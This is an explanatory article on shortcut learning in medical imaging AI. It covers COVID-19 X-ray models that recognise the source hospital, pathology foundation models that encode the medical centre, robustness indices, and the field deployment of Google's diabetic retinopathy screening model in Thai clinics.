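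Suppose 70% of COVID-19 patients at two hospitals are men, compared with 40% of the other patients. A model that recognises only sex, and gives men the higher score, has an AUC of (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65 at both hospitals. An external test would find no drop in AUC, although the model has learned nothing about lungs. Sex is easy to learn from these images. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports AUCs of at least 0.90 for predicting sex, age and body mass index from a single X-ray.

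DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it disappeared on outside data and that shortcuts common to both datasets supported some of the rest. This is plausible, but they did not directly measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed. Their warning about external tests doesn't depend on the exact share, and it affects how much weight such a test deserves.

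### Both classes from the same hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues tested models they had built themselves. As DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers had usually published directions for making a model rather than the trained model. The same directions can produce many different models, so the team built and audited hundreds. For future work, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

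Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested data of that kind. They used a Spanish collection whose positive and negative X-rays both came from 11 medical centres during the first spring of the pandemic, and kept only X-rays with a laboratory test from the same day. They compared it with COVIDx, a popular merged dataset that took all its negative images from one collection and its positive images from five others. They then made two more datasets by combining the positive images from each dataset with the negative images from the other.

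The table gives the range for four networks. Precision is the share of flagged X-rays that come from patients with the disease. Each test set had 300 X-rays per class, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5.

| Training data | Internal precision | Internal sensitivity | External precision | External sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, both classes | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
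| COVIDx, both classes | 0.96–0.98 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Spanish positives, COVIDx negatives | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |
| COVIDx positives, Spanish negatives | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |

For the last two rows, the external test swapped the sources of the two classes. Networks trained on COVIDx positives and Spanish negatives missed at least 92% of the Spanish COVID-19 X-rays. For networks trained on Spanish positives and COVIDx negatives, the precision and sensitivity figures imply that each one flagged more than 90% of the Spanish X-rays without COVID-19 as positive. The networks were mostly sorting images by source. Dhont and colleagues also tested COVID-Net, one of the best-known published models, as released. Its precision fell from 0.99 on COVIDx to 0.55 on the Spanish images, and its sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.41.

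Results were much more consistent when both classes came from the same hospitals, but scores were much lower because the networks could no longer infer the class from the image's source. When Dhont and colleagues lowered the decision threshold to catch 90% of cases, precision on outside images was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than flagging everyone. Some of the Spanish patients probably had mild infections with no visible signs on X-ray, which would limit any model or radiologist.

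### Removing the visible cues

Many of the suspected shortcuts lay outside the lungs, so an obvious remedy was to remove everything else. Ben Ahmed and colleagues did this with carefully prepared data. They gathered 655 COVID-19 X-rays from Spain, Germany and the United States, and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonia from before the pandemic. They chose only frontal views, used raw files where they could, avoided images copied from publications, and converted everything to one format. A program then located the lungs and cropped each image to a rectangle around them, which removed most of the letters, dates and arrows near the corners.

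They trained one model on German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources, which is worse than guessing. A second model used the same pair of Spanish collections as DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. Its AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones. The closer match between sources helped, and the second model may have learned some real signs of disease, but it still lost most of its advantage over guessing.

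Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained the first model further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, and its accuracy on those sources improved. They present this as a possible way to adapt a model to a new site. But each diagnosis again came from a single source, so the model may only have learned to recognize two more sources. They acknowledge that they did not show the model had learned medically relevant features, and that they had too few sources to establish the cause of the failures.

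A rectangle around the lungs still contains the heart, parts of the ribs and some background. Dhont and colleagues went further and blacked out every pixel outside the lungs before training. The four networks trained on COVIDx still had a precision of 0.95 to 0.98 on its test images but only 0.61 to 0.63 on the Spanish images. Dhont and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, which remained even after they applied the same brightness correction to all the images.

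*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* tested how well a network could identify an image's source with and without the area outside the lungs. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.93 on full images and 0.78 on images of the lungs alone. The study also reports an AUC of 0.9 for recognising COVID-19 in collections that had supplied no COVID-19 images for training. However, many of the negative images in that test came from one collection, which the source network still identified with an F1 of 0.91 after masking, so the COVID-19 model could have done well by recognising images from that collection.

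Researchers have also run the opposite experiment, removing the lungs. *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* reported that a network's accuracy barely changed when it was trained on images without lungs. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for five other conditions, using 93,203 images from PadChest. Its models, trained on full images, did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only lungs. Even a model trained and tested on images with a rectangle covering the lungs blacked out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray's direction of view.

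Some of that performance may be legitimate, since fluid around the lungs, for example, can show outside the masked area. A model trained on full images may also do badly on isolated lungs partly because its training included no such images. Neither point explains why pneumonia is so easy to predict with the lungs masked out.

### Beer, beans and knees

A team at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained a standard network on knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans, although a knee X-ray doesn't directly show either.

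The X-rays came from several clinical centres. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), the same team (Koback, Hill and colleagues) identified the centre from the image with over 95% accuracy and found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed between centres. Diet could also differ between centres, and it may vary with sex, age or weight, which a knee X-ray could partly reveal. The network may therefore have found real statistical associations, but they would not be evidence that beer leaves a mark on the knee.

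The team tried to remove the effects of the clinical site and the make of X-ray machine. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that this had only marginal success, because the models picked up other patterns instead. They could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, says a model prevented from learning one such cue "will instead learn another it previously ignored".

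The researchers caution that this shows only a potential for shortcuts, because a network that can recognise the year or the site may not use that information when trained for another task.

### What pixel maps can and cannot show

DeGrave and colleagues recommend requiring explanation methods before clinical use. Their own work supports using saliency maps to decide what to test next, but a map alone is weak evidence that a model is sound or that a particular cue caused its score.

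A map shows where a model is sensitive but doesn't show what it detects there. If a model identifies a hospital from the contrast of its images, the most influential pixels may still lie in the lungs, and the map will look reassuring. COVID-Net's developers had published maps suggesting that it often used relevant areas, yet it did little better than guessing on the Spanish images. Blacking out everything but the lungs makes the maps look even better because almost nothing else is left to highlight, but the lung area still contains traces of the image's source.

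Maps that look alarming can also mislead. Dhont and colleagues' maps often highlighted places where text and symbols appear, but removing these areas hardly changed the results. The original maps may have been accurate, because the team trained new networks on the masked images, and those networks could have switched to a different cue. Still, anyone who had treated the highlighted areas as the whole problem would have expected the masking to solve it. The maps also varied greatly between networks with similar scores, and they seldom concentrated on the lungs, even for the networks trained on the Spanish data, whose performance had held up on outside images.

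Ben Ahmed and colleagues used another mapping method to check whether further training had made their model rely on the lungs, but the results were inconclusive. The knee researchers could produce maps even for predictions about refried beans, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls those maps spurious. A highlighted patch of bone can look like a finding even when the prediction makes no medical sense.

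## Cancer tissue slides: models that encode the medical centre

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of tumour samples from more than 140 medical centres. It holds over 20,000 digital images of tissue slides from 24 types of tumour, with clinical and genetic data, and many research groups have trained or tested models on it. Its provenance is much better documented than that of the merged COVID-19 datasets. Each sample has a code identifying its medical centre and cancer type, and the archive required samples to consist of at least 80% tumour nuclei.

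*Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) used these codes to trace 8,579 slides to 141 centres. Fifty-seven of the centres had contributed only one type of cancer (perhaps slightly fewer, because some centres appear under more than one name). A model that recognised one of those centres could identify the cancer type without learning anything about tumours.

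Slides carry traces of their centre because laboratories prepare and scan them differently. Staff freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. They then stain thin sections with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes whose colour and strength depend on the recipe and staining time. The scanners that digitise the slides differ in calibration, resolution and image compression. The patients also differ between centres.

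Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which medical centre a slide came from, using slides of six cancers. The average AUC for distinguishing one centre's slides from all the others ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Networks that received only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the slide-based networks' performance.

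The usual remedy is colour normalisation, which adjusts each image's colours towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, including converting the slides to greyscale, but the AUC for identifying the centre stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer. Normalisation reduced some differences in overall colour but hardly changed texture (how the brightness of nearby pixels is related).

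A network can pick up these traces without being trained to identify centres. Dehkharghanian and colleagues fed a small classifier the internal features of DenseNet, a network trained on everyday photographs. The classifier identified the correct centre for 70% of slides from the 24 largest contributors. With features from KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA, it was right for 86%. KimiaNet's features also did better within every cancer type, so their advantage didn't come only from differences in which cancers each centre supplied. Learning to classify cancers from this archive seems to have made the network pick up more of the centres' traces.

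### Keeping each centre on one side of the test

Developers often test a model by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, three parts, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. If they divide the slides without regard to medical centre, most centres will have slides in both the training and test sets, and a model can score higher on the test by recognising which centre a slide came from.

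Howard and colleagues instead kept all the slides from each centre in one part of the data. Assigning centres at random could leave one part with very few positive cases, so they used an optimisation method to balance the classes as evenly as possible. The 58 features they wanted to predict included tumour grade, gene mutations, survival and ancestry. The method balanced the classes perfectly for 32 of these features but left seven badly unbalanced, all in colorectal cancer.

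Separating the centres lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that had been predictable in ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer significantly predictable. The average hides large differences:

| Feature | Cancer | AUC, centres mixed | AUC, centres separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
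| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucinous tissue type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Under the stricter test, models still predicted most of the tested features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as the grade of kidney tumours and whether a breast cancer is lobular or ductal. They also still predicted several mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. No one could have worked out which models would pass this test from the quality of TCGA's documentation alone.

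Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance affects their scores, and slides from an unfamiliar centre can be harder even for a model that relies only on the tumour. More direct evidence of shortcuts comes from the University of Chicago, the only centre where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Models tested with mixed centres wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from its European-ancestry patients more often than models tested with separated centres did. This is the expected result if the first group had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry, but the comparison involved only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

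Colour normalisation helped somewhat. Separating the centres eliminated 17.5% of the predictable features with the best normalisation method, compared with 36% without normalisation. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend normalisation, but not as a substitute for separating the centres.

A centre-separated test gives some of the benefit of an external test without requiring new data. It is possible only because TCGA recorded where each slide came from. Curation therefore contributed to trust by allowing a better test, though the results were often unfavourable to the models. The method can't detect a trace that all the slides in an archive share, so Howard and colleagues still regard external testing as the gold standard.

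### The robustness index

Many pathology developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A pathology foundation model learns from huge numbers of unlabelled slides. It turns each small patch of a slide into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers then train a much smaller classifier on the embeddings.

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that a simple classifier could recover the medical centre from the embeddings of every foundation model tested, even though these models were trained on more varied slides. The classifier's accuracy was above 90% for most models on lung cancer slides from TCGA and nearly perfect on Camelyon16, a collection of lymph node slides.

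De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether biology or the centre has more influence on how a model arranges its embeddings. For each patch i, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these neighbours had the same biological class y, here the type of cancer, and how many came from the same centre c. The robustness index is the ratio of the two counts, each summed over all patches:

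R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

The inner sums run over the neighbours j of patch i, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

For a small example, take a breast cancer patch from centre A and look at only five neighbours:

| Neighbour | Cancer | Centre | Same class? | Same centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
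| 3 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 4 | Breast | B | Yes | No |
| 5 | Liver | A | No | Yes |

Two neighbours share the patch's cancer type and four share its centre, so the index for this patch alone would be 2/4, or 0.5. Values below 1 mean that similar embeddings are more likely to share a centre than a cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancers and five TCGA centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and UNI scored 0.88. Phikon scored 0.84, while Phikon-v2, which was meant to improve on it, scored 0.74. Even with Virchow2, a simple classifier trained on the model's embeddings identified the centre with 95.7% accuracy and the cancer type with 78.6%.

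### PathoROB

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, uses a modified version of this index. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, with slides from TCGA, the Camelyon lymph node collections and a collection of oesophageal cancers. Kömen and colleagues developed the benchmark and used it to evaluate 20 foundation models. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692.

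These scores are on a different scale from de Jong and colleagues' index, so 0.877 is not a worse result than 1.2. PathoROB ignores neighbours that match in both class and centre, or in neither, because they don't show which of the two made the embeddings similar. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class but another centre, and OS the number with another class but the same centre. The index is then:

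RI = SO / (SO + OS)

In the example above, neighbour 4 is the only SO neighbour and neighbours 2, 3 and 5 are OS neighbours, so the score is 1/4, or 0.25. The score runs from 0 to 1, and biology and centre are level at 0.5, rather than at 1 as in the earlier ratio. For the same set of neighbours, both indices always put the same one ahead, because a neighbour that matches in both respects adds one to both the top and the bottom of the earlier ratio.

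They can still disagree in practice, because the patches and neighbourhoods differ. UNI2-h scored 0.93 on the earlier index, just below level. In tests by Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026), it scored 0.757 on PathoROB, well above level. The choice of slides matters even within PathoROB, where Phikon-v2 scored 0.768 on the oesophageal slides and 0.019 on the lymph node slides. A single robustness score is therefore a weak guide to how a model will handle a tissue or a group of hospitals outside the benchmark.

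### Encoding a cue and using it

As with hospital recognition in chest X-rays, being able to predict the medical centre from a model's embeddings doesn't prove that a diagnosis based on them depends on the centre. A foundation model learns without labels to represent whatever makes images differ, and slides from different centres look different. A classifier built on the embeddings could in principle use the numbers that describe the tumour and ignore those that describe the laboratory. De Jong and colleagues discuss this objection, and there is good evidence for part of it.

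A cue can be read from a network's outputs even if the network never learned to use it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, found that even an untrained network's outputs revealed where a scan came from. The untrained network scored 0.98, slightly higher than the 0.94 of a network pretrained on brain scans. Since the untrained network had learned nothing, the information was just still present after the scan had passed through it.

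A model that encodes a cue more strongly doesn't always perform worse. Ebbert and Della Corte tested how well seven models could identify which of nine prostate biopsy slides a patch came from, and what grade of cancer, if any, it showed. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, encoded the slide's identity most strongly, with 90.3% accuracy compared with about 11% for guessing. It was also the best at grading tissue on slides left out of training, with 59.7% accuracy compared with 47.2% for Virchow2. With so few slides, all from one institution, the study shows only that a model can encode a slide's identity strongly and still generalise comparatively well.

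De Jong and colleagues found evidence on the other side by looking at errors. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for the mistakes. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about one in five misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. All ten models showed the effect to some degree.

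A classifier that relies on neighbours uses the whole embedding, so it can't exclude information about the centre. De Jong and colleagues therefore tried logistic regression, which can give some of the embedding's numbers little weight. It tended to misclassify the same patches that the first method got wrong because of their centre. This suggests that the centre affects both methods, although some of those patches may simply be hard to classify.

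Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a more controlled experiment on whole slides. They took slides from two centres at a time and built training sets of equal size with progressively stronger links between centre and diagnosis. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when centre and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when each centre supplies only one class. With two equally common classes, V is 0.5 if centre A supplies 75% of the cancers and 25% of the benign slides. The test slides never had this link, so any loss of accuracy came from what the classifier learned in training.

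For most of the six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy fell as the link grew, and the size of the loss depended on the model. On breast cancer slides, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes), averaged over the whole range of V, was about 89% for CONCH and 62% for Kaiko. That gap partly reflects how well each model handles the task without a shortcut, but CONCH also remained notably accurate when the link was strong.

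This experiment shows how both sides can be right. The centre information in an embedding does little harm when centre and diagnosis are unrelated in the classifier's training data. When they are related, most classifiers use the centre information as a shortcut. The developer of a foundation model can't rule this out by curating the original slides well, because a link between centre and diagnosis may first appear years later, in a hospital's own small dataset.

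Testing the adapted model at another institution would often expose the problem, but few studies report such a test. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm an independent external test in only 173 (24.5%).

### Subtracting the centre

If the centre's trace is separate from the signs of disease, it should be possible to remove it from the embeddings without losing accuracy. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tried this on 5,036 stomach tissue slides from five Korean hospitals by subtracting each hospital's average embedding from all of that hospital's embeddings. This removes any constant offset that a scanner or staining recipe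 adds. It needs no diagnoses, and ten slides were enough to set it up for a new hospital.

They then held out each hospital in turn and tested how well classifiers detected cancer there. Subtracting the averages raised the mean AUC of one simple classifier from 0.843 to 0.851 and that of a more complex one from 0.820 to 0.827. Gains this small may be due to chance, but there was no sign that removing part of the hospital's trace reduced accuracy overall. At one of the five hospitals, the complex classifier's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.850.

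Other methods remove more than the average. LEACE, for example, changes the embeddings so that no linear classifier, such as a logistic regression, can recover the chosen attribute. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) explains that this guarantee covers only the data used to fit the method. A nonlinear classifier might also recover the attribute.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the centre's influence afterwards without bias, because patients differ between centres and the signs of disease therefore probably overlap with the signs of the centre. As a made-up example, suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, and cancer makes up 90% of the slides at hospital A and 10% at hospital B. The hospital averages are then 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting each hospital's average from its own slides gives 0.1 for a cancer slide from A and −0.1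 for a healthy slide from B, which reduces the difference between them from 1 to 0.2.

In the Korean data, cancer made up between 29% and 49% of each hospital's slides, so this problem was mild. Carretero and colleagues tested a harder case with ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts each centre's average and spread and is meant to preserve biological differences. ComBat lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. One combination of model and classifier lost more than eight percentage points on breast cancer slides. Such corrections seem safest when centre and disease are nearly unrelated, which is also when using the centre helps a classifier least.

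### Fine-tuning for robustness

Two studies from 2026 changed the foundation models themselves. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten of them, meaning that they trained the existing models a little further, and raised the average PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced a similar method, SPECTRA, and applied it to seven models. Five models appear in both studies:

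| Model | PathoROB score in Filiot and colleagues' tests | PathoROB score with SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.470 → 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.757 → 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.759 → 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.800 → 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.861 → 0.909 |

SPECTRA depends on an unusual dataset called PLISM. Its makers cut adjacent sections from samples of 46 types of human tissue, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. This gives 91 images of nearly the same tissue, aligned so that each location in one image corresponds to the same location in the others.

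At each training step, SPECTRA picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations. For each patch in the first image, the model has to find the patch from the same location among the 900 in the second. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can only use the tissue to find the match.

Here, careful data curation did make models more robust, because the curators had identified the unwanted influences in advance and varied them while keeping the tissue nearly constant. Balancing pneumonia cases between hospitals follows the same logic and has a similar limit. The training images can train a model to disregard stains and scanners, but they do little to train it to disregard differences in how hospitals fix tissue, because the adjacent sections come from the same prepared samples and were therefore fixed the same way.

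SPECTRA changed a simple classifier's accuracy on PathoROB's tasks by no more than half a percentage point. The models became better at matching tissue across stains and scanners not used in SPECTRA's training, but several became less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence scores matched their accuracy less closely.

Filiot and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models did better overall on three other benchmarks. Their headline gain of 43% is in rankings, and the underlying scores improved less. The average on slide-level tasks, for example, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Still, even a small rise in accuracy suggests that much of what the models had encoded about scanners and stains was no use for diagnosis.

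They also automatically grouped Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch centres not used in fine-tuning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups' agreement with the centres fell from 0.46 before fine-tuning to 0.01 afterwards, while their agreement with whether a patch contained cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67.

Both sets of results warrant caution. SPECTRA's PathoROB scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Filiot and colleagues had not published their training data or procedure as of September 2026, so other groups could not repeat the work. Filiot's team also acknowledges that the index is a proxy, which does not directly measure how well a model would predict, for example, a patient's survival at a new hospital.

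### Measuring robustness image by image

The centre can also still dominate for some images when the average is high. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that PathoROB's index does not score individual images and leaves many of them out. On the lymph node slides, between 54% and 90% of the patches, depending on the model, had no SO or OS neighbours close enough to count. Two models' scores may therefore be based on different patches.

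Their alternative gives every image a margin. Let d(SO) be the average distance from an image to its five nearest neighbours with the same class but another centre, and d(OS) the average distance to the five nearest with another class but the same centre:

margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

If d(SO) is 0.2 and d(OS) is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means that images of the same disease from other centres are closer than images of something else from the same centre, and a negative margin means the reverse.

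Grisi and colleagues calculated margins for 20 foundation models. On the lymph node slides, 13 had a positive median, but every model had some patches with a margin of zero or less, for which the centre dominated. The share of such patches ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median of 0.20, but the share was 13% for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH. If these patches were concentrated in one hospital or one type of tumour, a model could look robust on average and still be unsafe for patients at that hospital or with that tumour.

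Knowing what a model trained on helps to interpret these rankings. Midnight-12k, which trained only on TCGA, came seventh on the lymph node slides but first on slides from TCGA, and a further analysis suggests that training on TCGA contributed to the higher ranking. That training doesn't fully explain the result, because other models trained on TCGA had no comparable advantage on its slides, and Midnight-12k also came first on the oesophageal slides.

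How strongly a model encodes the centre is a fairly good predictor of how much a classifier built on it will use the centre, if the classifier's training data link centre to diagnosis. On the lymph node slides, the models whose embeddings revealed the centre most accurately nearly always had the lowest median margins. Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between centre and diagnosis, much as Carretero and colleagues had done. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy. Across the three collections, the rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 for test slides from centres represented in training, and 0.64 to 0.85 for slides from new centres.

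Calculating a margin requires a biological label and a recorded centre for every image. Grisi and colleagues suggest using low margins to find the tumour or patient types on which a particular model is weakest, but they have not yet tested this. A centre label also combines the effects of stain, scanner and fixation without showing which is responsible.

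## Diabetic eye disease: a carefully labelled model in the clinic

The strongest case for careful curation comes from a Google model that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the blood vessels of the retina. The disease can cause blindness, but early treatment can save sight, so most guidelines recommend yearly screening for people with diabetes. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and a grader rates the image on a five-step scale: no disease, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Patients with moderate or worse disease, or with signs of macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), need closer follow-up.

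### How Google labelled the images

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, gathered 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network, and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded them, giving each image three to seven grades. To check the graders' consistency, the team showed them about 10% of the images a second time. The team also included extra images of diseased eyes, so that 28% of the development images showed disease serious enough for referral, compared with 8% in the American test set.

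The American test set had 9,963 images from EyePACS sites that the team had not used in development. The second set, the public Messidor-2 collection, had 1,748 images from three French hospitals that had supplied no training data, so it was an external test. Seven or eight ophthalmologists, chosen for their consistency, graded every test image, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The model's AUC was 0.991 on the American images and 0.990 on the French ones. At a decision threshold suited to screening, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity 93.4% on the American images, compared with 96.1% and 93.9% on the French ones. The model therefore performed almost as well at new hospitals, unlike the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, which had lost much of their apparent skill.

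Repeated grading mattered because specialists often disagree about these images. All eight graders of the American test set agreed on only 19.6% of the images that needed referral. But an experiment in the same paper suggests that the extra grades helped more with measuring the model than with training it. Giving each training image more grades did not improve performance. The team then kept the trained model fixed and reduced the grades on the tuning set, the held-back images that developers use to choose settings, from an average of 4.5 per image to one. Measured performance was 36% lower because the single grades were less accurate, and the model's disagreements with them were counted as errors.

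Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018), in *Replication study*, tried to reproduce Google's result with public images that had one grade each. They used the same network design and got an AUC of 0.94 on EyePACS images and 0.80 on Messidor-2. The difference in labels may explain the gap between these scores and Google's, but so may the different training images and the settings they had to guess. Voets and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The single grades on their EyePACS test images may also have lowered the 0.94 score without the model being any worse.

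Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which features their model uses. They took images from hundreds of clinics with several types of camera, partly to reduce the risk that the model would rely on traces of the equipment. The French result is what we would expect if this precaution worked.

Google and Thai eye specialists then tested the model on archived photographs from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* that the model's sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 96.8%, compared with 73.4% for the local graders. Its specificity was 95.6%, compared with 98.0% for the graders. Both sensitivities are probably too high, because specialists mostly reviewed cases where the model and the grader disagreed. Correcting for this lowered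 the model's sensitivity to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%.

This test left out 4,595 of 29,943 images because the local grader, the model or both had marked them as too poor to grade. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warned that the omission may have inflated the model's accuracy and called for a prospective study of image quality.

### Rejected photographs in eleven Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the model with patients. Over eight months, they regularly visited eleven Thai clinics, watched the nurses at work and interviewed them. They found that under the old procedure, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to a remote specialist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another one to two weeks for answers. The model could in principle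 give a result in under ten minutes.

In practice, the model often gave no result, because its designers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality to avoid unreliable readings. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or partly dark.

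When the model rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when the model rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. The model also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection could delay a whole clinic. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the travel and expense a referral could involve.

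The field study also found benefits. Nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own. The team also changed the procedure so that a rejected photograph no longer led automatically to a referral. Instead, eye specialists began to review the ungradable images alongside the patients' records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

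### Why better labels would not have revealed the problem

A label records what a photograph shows, so it cannot be used to predict how many photographs from a particular clinic the model will accept. That depends on the lighting, the camera, the patient's pupils and how much time a nurse has for each picture. Doubling the number of grades on every image would not have given Google any information about the lighting in a clinic in Chiang Mai.

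The usual way of scoring the model also hid the problem. Sensitivity and specificity covered gradable images only, and the share of ungradable images differed greatly between datasets:

| Photographs | Who judged them ungradable | Share ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| French test set, 2016 | Ophthalmologists | 0.2% |
| American test set, 2016 | Ophthalmologists | 12% |
| Thai archive, 2019 | Local grader, model or both | 15% |
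| Eleven Thai clinics, 2020 | Model | More than 20% |

The French set was the least informative for this purpose, even though it has almost no poor-quality images and is the kind of collection that seems best from its description.

A short calculation shows how much a high rejection rate can cost. Let u be the share of patients whose images the model rejects, p the prevalence of referable disease among the rest, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity. If every rejection leads to a referral, the share of patients referred is:

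u + (1 − u)[p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)]

At a prevalence of 8%, and with the American test's sensitivity of 97.5% and specificity of 93.4%, a clinic with no rejected images would refer about 14% of its patients. If the model rejected the images of 21% of patients and the clinic referred them all, it would refer about 32%. Its specialists would have more than twice as many patients to see, while the reported sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

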